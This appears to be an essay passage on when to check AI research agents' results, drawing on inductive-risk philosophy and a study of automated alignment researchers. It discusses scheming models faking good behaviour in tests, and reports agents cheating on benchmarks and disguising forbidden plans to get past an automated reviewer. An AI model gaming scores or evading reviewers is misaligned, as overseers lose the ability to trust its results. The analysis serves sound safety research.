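When a check is available and worth considering, the threshold for skipping it is *c*/(*dL*), so doubling the loss halves the error probability the company can tolerate. Across the three examples, the threshold falls by a smaller factor than the loss rises, because checks also become more expensive and less effective. The loss for C is 100 million times the loss for A, but the threshold is only about 33,000 times lower.

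The gain does not appear in *c*/(*dL*) because, if the result is true, the company gets the gain with or without a check. An executive therefore can't justify skipping an affordable check by citing the release's value, though she can cite the cost of delay, which is part of *c*.

A less effective check raises the error probability at which a company can justify skipping it. If reviewers could catch 90% of the errors in claims like C, the threshold for accepting C unchecked would be an error probability of about 1 in a million. At a catch rate of 30%, it is 3 in a million. The threshold rises because the company gains less from checking, but an unchecked claim is as dangerous as before. A laboratory that skips review because it rarely finds anything might be right to save the money, but it has no extra reason to believe its results.

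For C, making the check cheaper hardly helps either. Even if a check that caught 30% of errors were free, the company should reject the claim at any error probability above about 1.4 in 10,000. Catching more errors helps more. If the check caught 99% of errors at the original price, the company could check the claim and then use it at error probabilities up to about 1%.

Catch rates are also hard to know. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes using one AI system to attack economic proofs written with another. It warns that a verifier's failure to break a claim does not certify the claim. If both systems rely on the same flawed lemma, the error passes through, so the catch rate for such errors may be close to zero even if the verifier finds many others. The verifier also raised false alarms, which a person had to sort out. False alarms make checking less attractive. If a check of Result A wrongly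 rejected one good data loader in ten, the threshold for skipping the check would rise from 11% to about 16%.

The more work is waiting for review, the more a reader gives up by checking any one piece. In Kuhle's model, readers have a fixed amount of attention, so each check takes away the chance to check something else. As writing becomes easier and papers multiply, readers give up more with each check. They therefore check a narrower band of authors, ignoring more of the little-known ones and trusting more of the established ones. In the limit, they check almost nothing and trust anyone whose error rate is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). For Result A, this happens when a check means giving up the equivalent of three researcher-days instead of one, which raises the threshold for accepting a data loader unread from 11% to 33%. Each decision may be reasonable given the backlog, but the company ends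 up relying on many more faulty loaders. Kuhle notes that the process reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing.

Reviewers can also choose how thoroughly to check. In Lijo's model, the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with the time spent looking for it. Suppose a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error in a flawed draft and ten minutes to repair it, while a missed error causes a loss of 600 minutes. Checking is worth starting only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong (5/(600 − 10)). This threshold is the rule *c*/(*dL*) applied to the first moment of checking.

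If more than 0.85% of an agent's drafts contain errors, a reviewer who knows the true error rate spends just long enough on each draft to bring the share with missed errors down to 0.85%. That takes about twelve minutes per draft if 10% of drafts are wrong and less than a minute if 1% are. A more accurate agent therefore saves reviewing time at first, but the finished work becomes more accurate only once the agent's error rate falls below 0.85% and reviewers stop checking.

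When drafts are wrong often enough to need careful checking, underestimating the error rate does more harm than overestimating it. A reviewer who thinks the agent is ten times better than it is loses about 33 minutes per draft, once missed errors are counted, while one who thinks it ten times worse loses about seven. Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The test used one AI model working under explicit costs, so it doesn't show how much misplaced trust would affect people.

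### Whose error rate?

The *p* in these formulas is the probability that this particular result is wrong, given everything the company knows about it. The agent's overall error rate can be a poor estimate of *p*.

Suppose that 90% of an agent's data loaders handle a familiar file format and have a 2% fault rate, while the other 10% handle an unfamiliar format and have a 32% fault rate. The company should check the loaders for the unfamiliar format, because their fault rate is above the 11% threshold. If it looked only at the average fault rate, which is 5%, it might accept all the loaders unread.

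The gap could be much wider for Result C. Agents might have an excellent record on safety assessments because nearly all the assessments concerned models too weak to scheme competently. That record would be weak evidence about the first model that could. The company may also look hardest for reasons to believe the assessment it most wants to be true, which is another reason not to treat C as typical of its class.

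People rely on averages when they judge research. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees read the same paper under different authors' names. Of the referees shown only the name of its Nobel laureate co-author, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those shown only the name of a junior co-author. An author's record is legitimate evidence about a paper, but the referees had read the paper itself, so the name probably should not have counted for so much.

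*The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI tools in regulated firms, notes that buyers usually ask vendors how accurate a tool is and says they should ask whether there are signs when it is wrong. If two agents have the same error rate, the one whose mistakes come with warning signs takes far less work to review, because reviewers can concentrate on the doubtful results. Some warning signs take almost no effort to collect. A firm can run the same input three times to see whether the answers agree, or check whether the passages the tool cites exist.

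An AI reviewer's score could serve the same purpose. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses a system in which a weak verifier scores each answer and a policy decides whether to accept it, reject it or send it to a stronger check that uses more resources. The best policy accepts answers that score above one cut-off, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to the stronger check. These are the three options above, applied with a separate estimate for each claim. The method works only as well as the scores track the truth, and a scheming model would have a reason to produce work that scores well.

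### Checking everything or nothing

In *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave manufacturers a similar rule for inspecting incoming parts. The rule uses the ratio of the cost of inspecting one part to the cost of letting a defective part into production. If the share of defective parts is below that ratio, the manufacturer should inspect no parts, and if it is above, every part. With a perfect check, *d* = 1, so *c*/(*dL*) becomes Deming's ratio, *c*/*L*.

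Inspecting half the parts is never the cheapest policy. Every part in the batch has the same chance of being defective, so if inspecting one is worth the money, inspecting the next is too. Sampling doesn't help either when the process is stable and its defect rate is known, because the sampled parts provide no further information about the rest.

According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, the rule requires, among other conditions, that the firm tests the finished product before it leaves and that a product with a defective part will fail that test. Deming's manufacturer therefore finds every bad part eventually and only has to decide whether to find it early. This roughly fits Result A, but it may not fit Result C.

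Research agents are also less stable than a well-run production line. A company may replace the underlying model every few months or give the agents new kinds of task, and each change may alter the error rate. When quality is erratic, spot checks can be worthwhile as a way of estimating *p* and finding out whether it is above or below the ratio.

### When checking is free

If a check costs nothing, *c*/(*dL*) is zero, and the company should always run the check before accepting a fallible result. This is a special case of I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that a coherent decision maker always prefers to collect free evidence before choosing rather than ignore it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Another forerunner is a note by Frank Ramsey, published long after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*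 (Ramsey, 1990).

Someone who looks at the evidence can still do whatever she would have done without it, so looking can't lower her expected value. If there is some chance that the evidence will change her decision for the better, looking raises it. Good's proof assumes she learns something for certain, but a check often only shifts a person's confidence. Graves (1989) extended the proof to such uncertain evidence in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*.

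AI review is cheap enough that the theorem supports running it on nearly everything, but even a free check is worthless if its result can't change the decision. Suppose that Result C has a 1% chance of being false and passes a check that catches 30% of errors. The chance that it is false drops only to about 0.7%, still some 70 times the 1 in 10,000 at which using it would break even. The company would therefore reject C whether or not the check found an error.

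The theorem also assumes that the decision maker knows how strong the evidence is. An executive who treats a clean AI review as near-proof may accept a claim she would otherwise have rejected. Good's proof doesn't cover her because she isn't updating on the evidence correctly, so even a free check could leave her worse off than no check.

### Can the stakes be too high for any result?

As *L* grows, *G*/(*G* + *L*) shrinks towards zero. If the loss were infinite, no error probability above zero would be low enough. A company could never rely on Result C, even after a check, unless the check caught every error. Since no empirical research is certain, it seems the company could never act on such a result.

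The trouble comes from counting rejection as zero, when doing without a result often causes harm. If the company rejects a deception probe that works, it misses the deception the probe would have caught. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when malaria is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly. They want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Treating wrongly and failing to treat can both be grave mistakes, but the danger of untreated malaria lowers the probability doctors require before treating it.

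The formula can include this. Suppose that if the company rejects C, it will follow another plan that has a probability *r* of ending in the same disaster. Rejecting is then worth −*rL* instead of zero, and accepting is at least as good when

*p* ≤ (*G* + *rL*)/(*G* + *L*).

As *L* grows, the right-hand side now approaches *r*. If the other plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the company may prefer to act on C at error probabilities up to about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times the earlier figure. Very high stakes therefore don't rule out every option, but they do make the size of the gain irrelevant, so the company should choose whichever option is least likely to end in disaster.

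This doesn't make it reasonable to skip the check. A company that finds an error in C can still fall back on the other plan, so the check saves almost as much as before. The threshold for accepting C unchecked stays at about 3 in a million. It rises only if the company can't spare the time to check. If the delay carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of the disaster, that would count as another 10,000 researcher-days of checking and raise the threshold to about 37 in a million.

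Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* applies the comparative standard to handing over nearly all safety research and strategy to AI systems, recommending it only when the developer's best guess is that this beats the alternatives. The post calls the point where the options are equally good the "indifference point" and says it "might eventually be extremely risky as we run out of time". Even with a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers, the post tentatively puts the chance that the AI systems would manage the risks at over 90%.

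A chance of failure near one in ten is about a thousand times the break-even figure for C when rejection does no harm. It could be tolerable only if every alternative were about as dangerous. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the estimate of *r*, and the people who make that estimate may want to proceed. They can inflate it by comparing the release with a reckless competitor's and leaving out slower options. Redwood Research says that buying more time for safety work would be highly preferable. If waiting is possible, *r* should be the risk of waiting.

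### Comparison with human researchers

Human research is fallible too, and Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, uses this comparison to argue for relying on AI agents. He imagines a developer who can either hand the remaining safety work to agents or continue with human oversight, and he asks which is safer, not whether either is safe enough. Human staff leak secrets, make mistakes and grow tired of false alarms. They want their colleagues' approval as well as to do their jobs well. Agents could have comparable faults and still leave the developer no worse off.

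Clymer starts with agents that behave at least as safely as people in tests that closely resemble the real work. He thinks it would be odd for their behaviour to become much worse on such similar work unless something intelligent caused the change. An outsider might have tampered with the training data or might feed the agents malicious instructions. If the developer can rule out outside interference, the remaining possibility is that the agents behaved well in the tests to gain trust. Agents that were not faking should be about as safe at work as they were in the tests.

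Some of the work might take people years, and nobody can run a realistic test of that length. Clymer answers with an argument by induction. The agents begin by behaving safely, which includes continuing to look for faults in one another, using harder tests as the work gets harder. If they do this as well as human overseers would at each stage, the developer is never worse off than it would have been under human oversight. He compares the agents to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push, but admits he doesn't know whether they would behave like that.

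The argument assumes that the agents are at least as capable as the people they replace in everything the work requires, and that they are not faking good behaviour. It also assumes that their tests resemble the work or that the induction holds, and that their failures are no more alike than human failures are.

The premise about faking is a modest assumption for Result A, but it is close to the conclusion of Result C. If the agents that assess the next model run on that model or a near relative, assuming that they aren't scheming assumes much of what their assessment is supposed to show. The company would do better to use an older model, with separate evidence that it isn't scheming. Redwood Research's post has the same gap by design, since it mostly assumes that developers deal with scheming by other means.

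It is hard to establish how capable agents are at a task when people can't check the answers. One critic asked Clymer why agents that do well on tasks with checkable answers should also be good at judging whether a successor is safe. He replied that he would watch how the agents change their minds in response to new evidence, and trust those that did so as reasonably as the most reasonable people. This is a sensible test, but it relies on human judges to recognise good reasoning, and Irving and co-authors worry that such judges make systematic errors.

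The premise about failures matters because many agents may be copies of one model. Clymer points out that a bad idea could then spread through all of them, whereas a human colleague might have objected. Kuhle's model of literature summaries illustrates how shared errors can mislead a summary. Suppose that careful papers are right 80% of the time, independently of one another, and a summary reports the majority view. If the remaining papers all repeat the same wrong answer from one AI system, the summary will be wrong once those papers make up more than 37.5% of a large literature. Agents with the same error rate as people would still be less safe if reviewers found AI mistakes harder to catch.

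If all the premises hold, the argument supports using agents rather than human researchers to assess the model, but it doesn't show that the company should act on the agents' conclusions. Suppose human experts would wrongly clear a scheming model once in a hundred such assessments, and the agents are exactly as good. The company then loses nothing by using the agents. But if it can keep the model unreleased at little risk, a 1% chance of error is a hundred times too high for release, whoever did the research.

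## Who should set the bar when others will use the result?

The calculations so far assume that whoever accepts a result knows how it will be used. But often a team accepts a finding for its own purposes and writes it up, and then other people use it for things the team never considered.

Suppose three groups at the company want to use Result B, the deception probe. The first wants to sort transcripts so that a researcher reads the most suspicious ones first. The second wants to install the probe as one of several safety layers; the earlier figures were for this use. The third wants to cite the probe's clean readings as the main evidence for releasing a model. A check still takes 20 researcher-days and catches 60% of errors. The gains and losses are again invented.

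| | Sorting transcripts | One safety layer | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if the probe works | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Loss if it doesn't | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Accept unchecked up to | 33% | 0.17% | 3 in a million |
| Check first up to | 57% | 11% | 0.25% |

If the probe has a 5% chance of being bad, the first group should use it without checking, and the second should check it first. The third shouldn't rely on it even if it passes the check. No single standard for accepting "the probe works" suits all three groups, so somebody has to decide whose standard applies. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about the closely related question of whether scientists must consider the consequences of a mistake when they accept a hypothesis.

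### Rudner's argument

Philosophers of the 1930s and 1940s tried to keep values out of the core of science by separating how scientists discover hypotheses from how they justify them. As Heather Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, they held that justification should depend only on reason and evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter into justification too. He didn't rely on the familiar points that scientists choose their topics and have personal biases, because a critic could reply that choosing a topic comes before the science starts and that a good scientist tries to overcome her biases.

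Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had put the question to them in that form.

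Carl Hempel later called the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk". A research agent takes this risk whenever it writes "the probe works" in a summary. To write that, it must apply some standard of sufficient evidence, even if nobody chose that standard. The agent may have absorbed it from published papers, many of which concern questions where a mistake does little harm. Rudner thought that scientists who decide unconsciously how much evidence is enough leave part of their method "scientifically out of control", and that objectivity requires them to be explicit about their value judgments.

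### Could an agent just report probabilities?

Rudner's argument led Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, to the opposite conclusion. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires judging how serious an error would be, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all, because they can't know all the uses that others will make of them. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor may want the vaccine for children and a vet may want it for pet monkeys. The same evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, and the scientist can't tell from the hypothesis which use is intended. If she accepts or rejects it once and for all, she creates a needless conflict between the doctor and the vet. Jeffrey thought she should give both of them the probability that the hypothesis is true and let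 them decide for themselves.

For Result B, the agent would report a 5% chance that the probe is bad, and each group would compare that with its own thresholds. Jeffrey conceded that science doesn't look like this, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities. An agent, though, could attach a number to every claim with almost no extra work. In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) assume that an AI system's beliefs can be either probabilities or plain yes-or-no judgments, and they list pragmatic encroachment on such beliefs as a research topic.

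Rudner had anticipated the reply. He said that settling on a probability is itself accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability is *p*. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his own view, and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

Jeffrey seems right about the agent and Rudner about the person who reads its report. The agent can assign a probability of 5% without accepting any further claim about that number, just as a person can be fairly confident of something without having studied her own confidence. But a reader who uses the 5% in a calculation relies on a further claim about the agent, which may be false. The claim is that the agent is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the claims to which it gives a 5% probability are true.

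How sure she needs to be of the number depends on what she will do with it. For sorting transcripts, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 5% or 15%. For the release decision, the probe is worth checking if the true figure is 0.1%, but the company should leave it alone if the figure is 1%. The stakes therefore still matter, but they now affect how much evidence she needs of the agent's calibration. This is an improvement because one study of calibration can serve many results and many users.

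Calibrated probabilities can also be uninformative. If 95% of an agent's probes work, it can be perfectly calibrated by giving every probe a 95% chance of working, but nobody could use those probabilities to identify the bad probes.

The form of a report can also make the stakes relevant again. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion partly by considering the form in which scientists must report results to policy makers. Suppose the company's report template offers only "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, and an agent's probability falls near the line between two of them. In choosing between them, the agent weighs the risk of false comfort from rounding up against the risk of needless delay from rounding down, whether or not anyone has told it how.

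### Can research have standards of its own?

In "Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?" (1960), Isaac Levi disagreed with both sides. He thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that accepting one is different from choosing to act on it for a practical purpose. Acceptance requires a minimum probability, but that minimum can come from the rules of inference scientists commit to rather than from anyone's moral or personal preferences. Once committed to those rules, a scientist can assess a particular hypothesis without making further value judgments. Levi developed the idea in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), where an inquirer with no practical aim weighs the risk of error against the value of gaining information.

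Audi (1982) defends much of this in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*. He says Rudner confused the question of how well the evidence supports a hypothesis with the question of whether that support is enough for acceptance. In his view, a scientist can answer the second question with a standard she adopted beforehand on purely epistemic grounds. She might accept that a new drug is safe, believe that the evidence only just warrants this, and refuse to support its general use.

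A laboratory could give its agents rules of this kind, such as requiring a test on fresh data, several repeated runs and a minimum probability before an agent enters a finding in the company's records. The agent wouldn't need to know what anyone wanted the finding for, and readers would know what standards an entry had met. But people would still have to choose the minimum probability, and Levi did not settle in 1960 whether the rules of inference dictate the same minimum for every investigator.

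Agents also make it harder to keep accepting a finding separate from acting on it. Audi's scientist can believe that the drug is safe without using it. But if other agents automatically build on whatever is in the company's records, entering a finding there already puts it to use. Levi's distinction then works only if something makes later agents stop before they act on a finding.

### Choices made before there is a conclusion

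Jeffrey and Levi treat the evidence as given and ask what to do with it. Douglas, in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), argued that scientists take inductive risks while they are still producing the evidence. Her main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory rats, in which pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous, which may lead to unnecessary regulation, while leaving them out makes it look safer, which may leave people exposed. Anyone who reads only the final tumour count can't see how the pathologist classified the borderline slides.

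An agent that builds a deception probe makes many such choices, including which answers to count as deceptive, which transcripts to discard as faulty, which measure of success to report, and when to stop looking for improvements.

Suppose the test set contains 100 deceptive answers and the probe flags 80 of them. In 15 of the 20 it misses, the model said something true but misleading. The agent excludes these 15 because it decides they are not clear cases of deception. The probe's miss rate then falls from 20% to about 6% (5 of 85). Nobody has falsified anything, and the exclusion may be harmless if the probe is used to sort transcripts. But a company making a release decision may most need to catch the true but misleading answers.

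Reporting probabilities doesn't solve this, because the agent could be perfectly calibrated about how the probe performs on the answers it kept. The choice of test data can also make the statistics less reliable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists conditions under which a test score is a good estimate of performance on new cases. One is that the test data are independent of the model under test. An agent that tries fifty probes on the same answers and keeps the best no longer fully meets that condition. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that such dependence doesn't always invalidate the estimate, but it can make the margin of error much wider.

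The agent could record every choice, but a complete log would add to the material that nobody reads. Repeating the analysis under different choices and reporting the range would be more useful. Users would then learn that the probe misses between 6% and 20% of deceptive answers, depending on what counts as deception. Users can also tell the agent in advance which way to lean when in doubt. The release team, for example, might ask it to keep borderline cases in the test set and count them as deceptive. Neither approach would cover every choice, because the agent can only vary the ones it recognises as choices.

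Douglas has always held that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but are not themselves evidence. By that standard, an agent may count borderline answers as deceptive because missing deception is harmful, but it may not drop them because the company hopes to release the model.

The philosopher Brown finds recent defences of value-free science generally inadequate and says there is now a near-consensus that the ideal is untenable. That leaves open whose values should set the standard when a result has many users.

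### Reusing a result

The probe may enter the company's records as a tool for sorting transcripts. Months later, an agent drafting a release assessment finds the sentence "the probe detects deception" and cites it. The original team was right to accept a 5% chance of error for sorting transcripts, but the release team may not realise that the finding was accepted on such modest evidence.

One way to prevent this is for everyone to use the same standard, an approach Torsten Wilholt defended in "Bias and Values in Scientific Research" (2009). He discussed an industry-funded study of bisphenol A, a chemical that mimics oestrogen, that used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to oestrogen. Rudner's argument makes it hard to say what was wrong with this, since the sponsor could say that it merely cared more about avoiding false alarms. Wilholt answered that research communities adopt conventional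 standards so that scientists can trust each other's results without knowing each other's values, and that researchers who depart from those standards to get a preferred result betray that trust. Stephen John reached a similar conclusion about public communication in "Inductive Risk and the Contexts of Communication" (2015). The public has many different interests, so scientists who address it can't fit the standard to each listener and should keep it fixed.

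Suppose the company accepts a result only if its chance of error is at most 1%. The probe has a 5% chance of error, so it is rejected, and the sorting team loses a tool that would have been worth 90 researcher-days on average. A better probe with a 0.5% chance of error is accepted, although the release team shouldn't rely on it even after a check. In return, everybody knows what "accepted" means, and an agent can't quietly lower the standard for a result that somebody wants.

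A fixed standard also gives less protection when a decision depends on many results. Audi mentions the lottery paradox, in which a person accepts any claim that is at least 99.9% likely to be true. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, that person accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. Similarly, if a release assessment uses 100 findings that each have an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 63%.

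A second policy sets the standard by the highest stakes among the likely users. Stephen Grimm explores a similar idea in "Knowledge, Practical Interests, and Rising Tides" (2015), where the stakes of other people who may rely on someone's information affect how good her evidence must be. Under this policy, the release team's threshold for the probe would apply to everyone. The sorting team could use the probe without checking it only if its chance of error were no more than about 3 in a million, and would have to abandon it if even a check left too much doubt for release. This makes reuse safer, but Jeffrey had already objected that the strictest standard is wrong for every user with less at stake. At an AI company, where almost any finding might end up in a safety assessment, the policy could stop ordinary research. It would also prevent low-risk uses that could show whether the probe works.

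There may be no single standard that is strictest for every use. A team that uses the probe to decide which models to investigate worries most about false alarms, while a team that uses it to clear models worries most about missed deception. Moving the cut-off to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

The third policy is to decide again, for each new use, whether to accept a result. Jeffrey allowed for this when he said that a scientist could decide acceptability separately in each case. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how to do it for test scores. They treat validity as a property of how people interpret or use a score, so a score that is valid for one purpose may not be valid for another. In the procedure they borrow from educational testing, the user states the inference she wants to draw, lists the conditions that would make it valid, gathers evidence for and against those conditions,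 and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

The release team wants to infer from the probe's test score that it would catch deception in the new model. That inference partly depends on the test answers coming from the same population as the answers the probe will face, but they came from an older model with different internal activations. The team could train a copy of the new model to deceive in known cases and see whether the probe detects it. If the probe catches crude lies but misses misleading truths, the team can cite its results as evidence against crude lies only. This check might show that the probe is much less reliable for release decisions than for sorting. The other two policies would not reveal that difference, because they address only how low the error probability must be and assume it is the same for every use.

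Fresh clearance seems the best of these policies for high-stakes decisions, but it takes time and depends on somebody noticing the new use. The company can make fresh clearance easier by recording each result's probability of error, the purpose it was accepted for and the choices that affected it most. A second team sorting similar transcripts from the same model wouldn't need to clear the result again, but a team would if it had more to lose from an error or was worried about a different kind of error. A modest shared standard is still useful for deciding which results enter the records.

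### Warnings and reassurances

Whichever conclusion would do more harm if it were false requires more evidence, so high stakes don't always call for a stricter standard. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, quote Douglas's comparison of emergency rooms with courts. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people for suspected heart attacks because missing a real one is so dangerous. Courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse.

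Result C is the claim that the next model is not scheming. Based on the earlier figures, the company should investigate if the chance of scheming exceeds 3 in a million, and hold the release unless it can get that chance below about 1 in 10,000.

Suppose an agent reports a sign of scheming, and the evidence gives the report a 1% chance of being right. The warning is almost certainly a false alarm, but a 1% chance of scheming is still about a hundred times too high for release. A reassurance with the same 1% chance of being right would be worthless. The company can therefore reasonably act on a warning with far weaker evidence than it would demand for a reassurance.

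This reasoning applies only to some uses of the warning. The company has reason to investigate the warning and delay the release, but no reason to believe that the model is scheming or to cite the model in later research as an example of scheming. The reasoning also assumes that waiting is much safer than releasing the model.

Time spent on false alarms also adds up. If agents raise a thousand warnings and each takes 1,000 researcher-days to investigate, the company can't pursue them all, even if the case for pursuing any one of them is strong. It would have to start with the most probable warnings and avoid rewarding agents for raising alarms regardless of quality.

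### Cold fusion

The same reasoning applies when the serious mistake is missing something good. Huw Price, who co-wrote *Gatekeeping*, calls the principle "Big Bang, Low Bar". If wrongly dismissing a claim would do great harm, less evidence should be needed to keep considering it. The paper applies this to cold fusion.

In March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop, in palladium electrodes loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A cheap source of clean energy would have been very valuable. Many groups tried and failed to reproduce the effect, and within months most physicists considered the claim discredited. In November, a panel for the US Department of Energy concluded that the experiments offered no convincing evidence of a useful energy source. An editor at *Nature* asked in print whether "unrestrained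 mockery" would have ended interest in the subject sooner.

Messinger and colleagues argue that the panel asked whether there was convincing evidence for the effect when, with so much at stake, it should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against it. They also say that most of the supposed replications didn't replicate the experiment, because Fleischmann and Pons hadn't published enough detail for anyone to repeat it. One well-known failure, at MIT, tested a single electrode, although Fleischmann and Pons said they saw excess heat in only 10% to 20% of theirs. Even if they were right, a test of one electrode would have found nothing at least 80% of the time.

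The case shows that rejecting a claim has its own downsides, and that people can easily slip from "we found no good evidence for it" to "it is false". It also shows how ridicule can make a mistake hard to correct. When the physicist Francesco Scaramuzzi presented newer results to colleagues in Rome in 1993, they were polite but, according to a friend who was there, did not take in what he said.

It doesn't show that cold fusion is real. A Google-funded programme of about 30 researchers reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of the effect, though the researchers said they hadn't managed to create all the conditions under which it supposedly occurs. Messinger and colleagues say it is highly probable that the critics dismissed some interesting science, but they have a stake in the matter. Two of them belong to a team in a US government programme on the subject, and they call their paper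 a "partial" history, meaning both incomplete and biased. They are most confident that the critics ignored the harm a wrongful dismissal could do, and that charge doesn't depend on whether the effect exists.

Even that charge seems too strong in the panel's case. The panel said it could not categorically disprove the claims, and it supported modest funding for well-designed experiments, which is roughly what a low bar should lead to. If funders had to keep every promising idea open until they had convincing evidence against it, they could hardly ever close one, because people can always promise a revolutionary energy source and it is hard to get evidence that something doesn't exist.

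The bar should depend on how much it costs to investigate a claim, as well as how much the claim would be worth if true. The government programme began with about $10 million. Suppose that, if cold fusion is real, it would be worth $1 trillion and the programme would have a 10% chance of establishing it. The money is then well spent if the chance that cold fusion is real exceeds 1 in 10,000. The same evidence would be far too weak to justify building a power station.

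The single electrode may be the most useful part of the story for automated research. Suppose an agent warns that a model sometimes deceives its users, and a second agent reruns the test once, sees no deception and files the warning as "failed to replicate". If the deception occurs in 10% of runs, a single rerun has a 90% chance of missing it. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 29 independent reruns.

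## How often are automated researchers wrong, and how often do people notice?

The thresholds in the earlier examples depend on invented values for the chance that a result is wrong and the chance that a check would find the error. Researchers have started to measure how often agents err, and the figures vary widely with the kind of work. Agents do best when a good test shows whether they have succeeded, and worst when somebody has to judge what the evidence means. Researchers know much less about how many of the agents' errors reviewers catch.

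### Work that benchmarks can score

The most favourable evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study in which agents retrained small language models to misbehave less. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' methods and scores.

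The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% of the time afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five standard tests for each failure. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the result on any one test. The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a measure of success), but only 26% for sycophancy.

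An agent that tries 150 methods against the same benchmarks may find one that does well on those benchmarks and little else. Chen and colleagues therefore hid one additional benchmark per failure from the agents. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains persisted when they applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For almost every failure, the gains also persisted under Petri, an automated auditor that invents new scenarios and talks to the model over several turns. But the improvement did not generalise when agents worked against only one benchmark, so the results were reliable partly because people had assembled a varied set of tests.

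All ten winning methods reduced the failure on the hidden benchmarks, so a company that had accepted those claims without reading the methods would have been right every time. But ten is a small sample. Agents that were wrong one time in five would still be right all ten times about 11% of the time.

A second claim, that the methods left the models' other abilities intact, is less secure. A version of the study on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, says the methods "preserve" general capability. Its appendix shows that the models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The methods still passed the capability check because it could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and the version with the more cautious title says "largely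 preserving". Somebody who saw only that the methods had passed would probably have missed a real decline in instruction following.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with people by asking 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

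Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how they scored, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it too high on average. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The comparison is good evidence that agents can search cheaply when they can see their scores, but it provides little evidence about whether their conclusions are more trustworthy than a person's.

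An AI monitor examined the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the 39 became a winning method. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents and may have missed some cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

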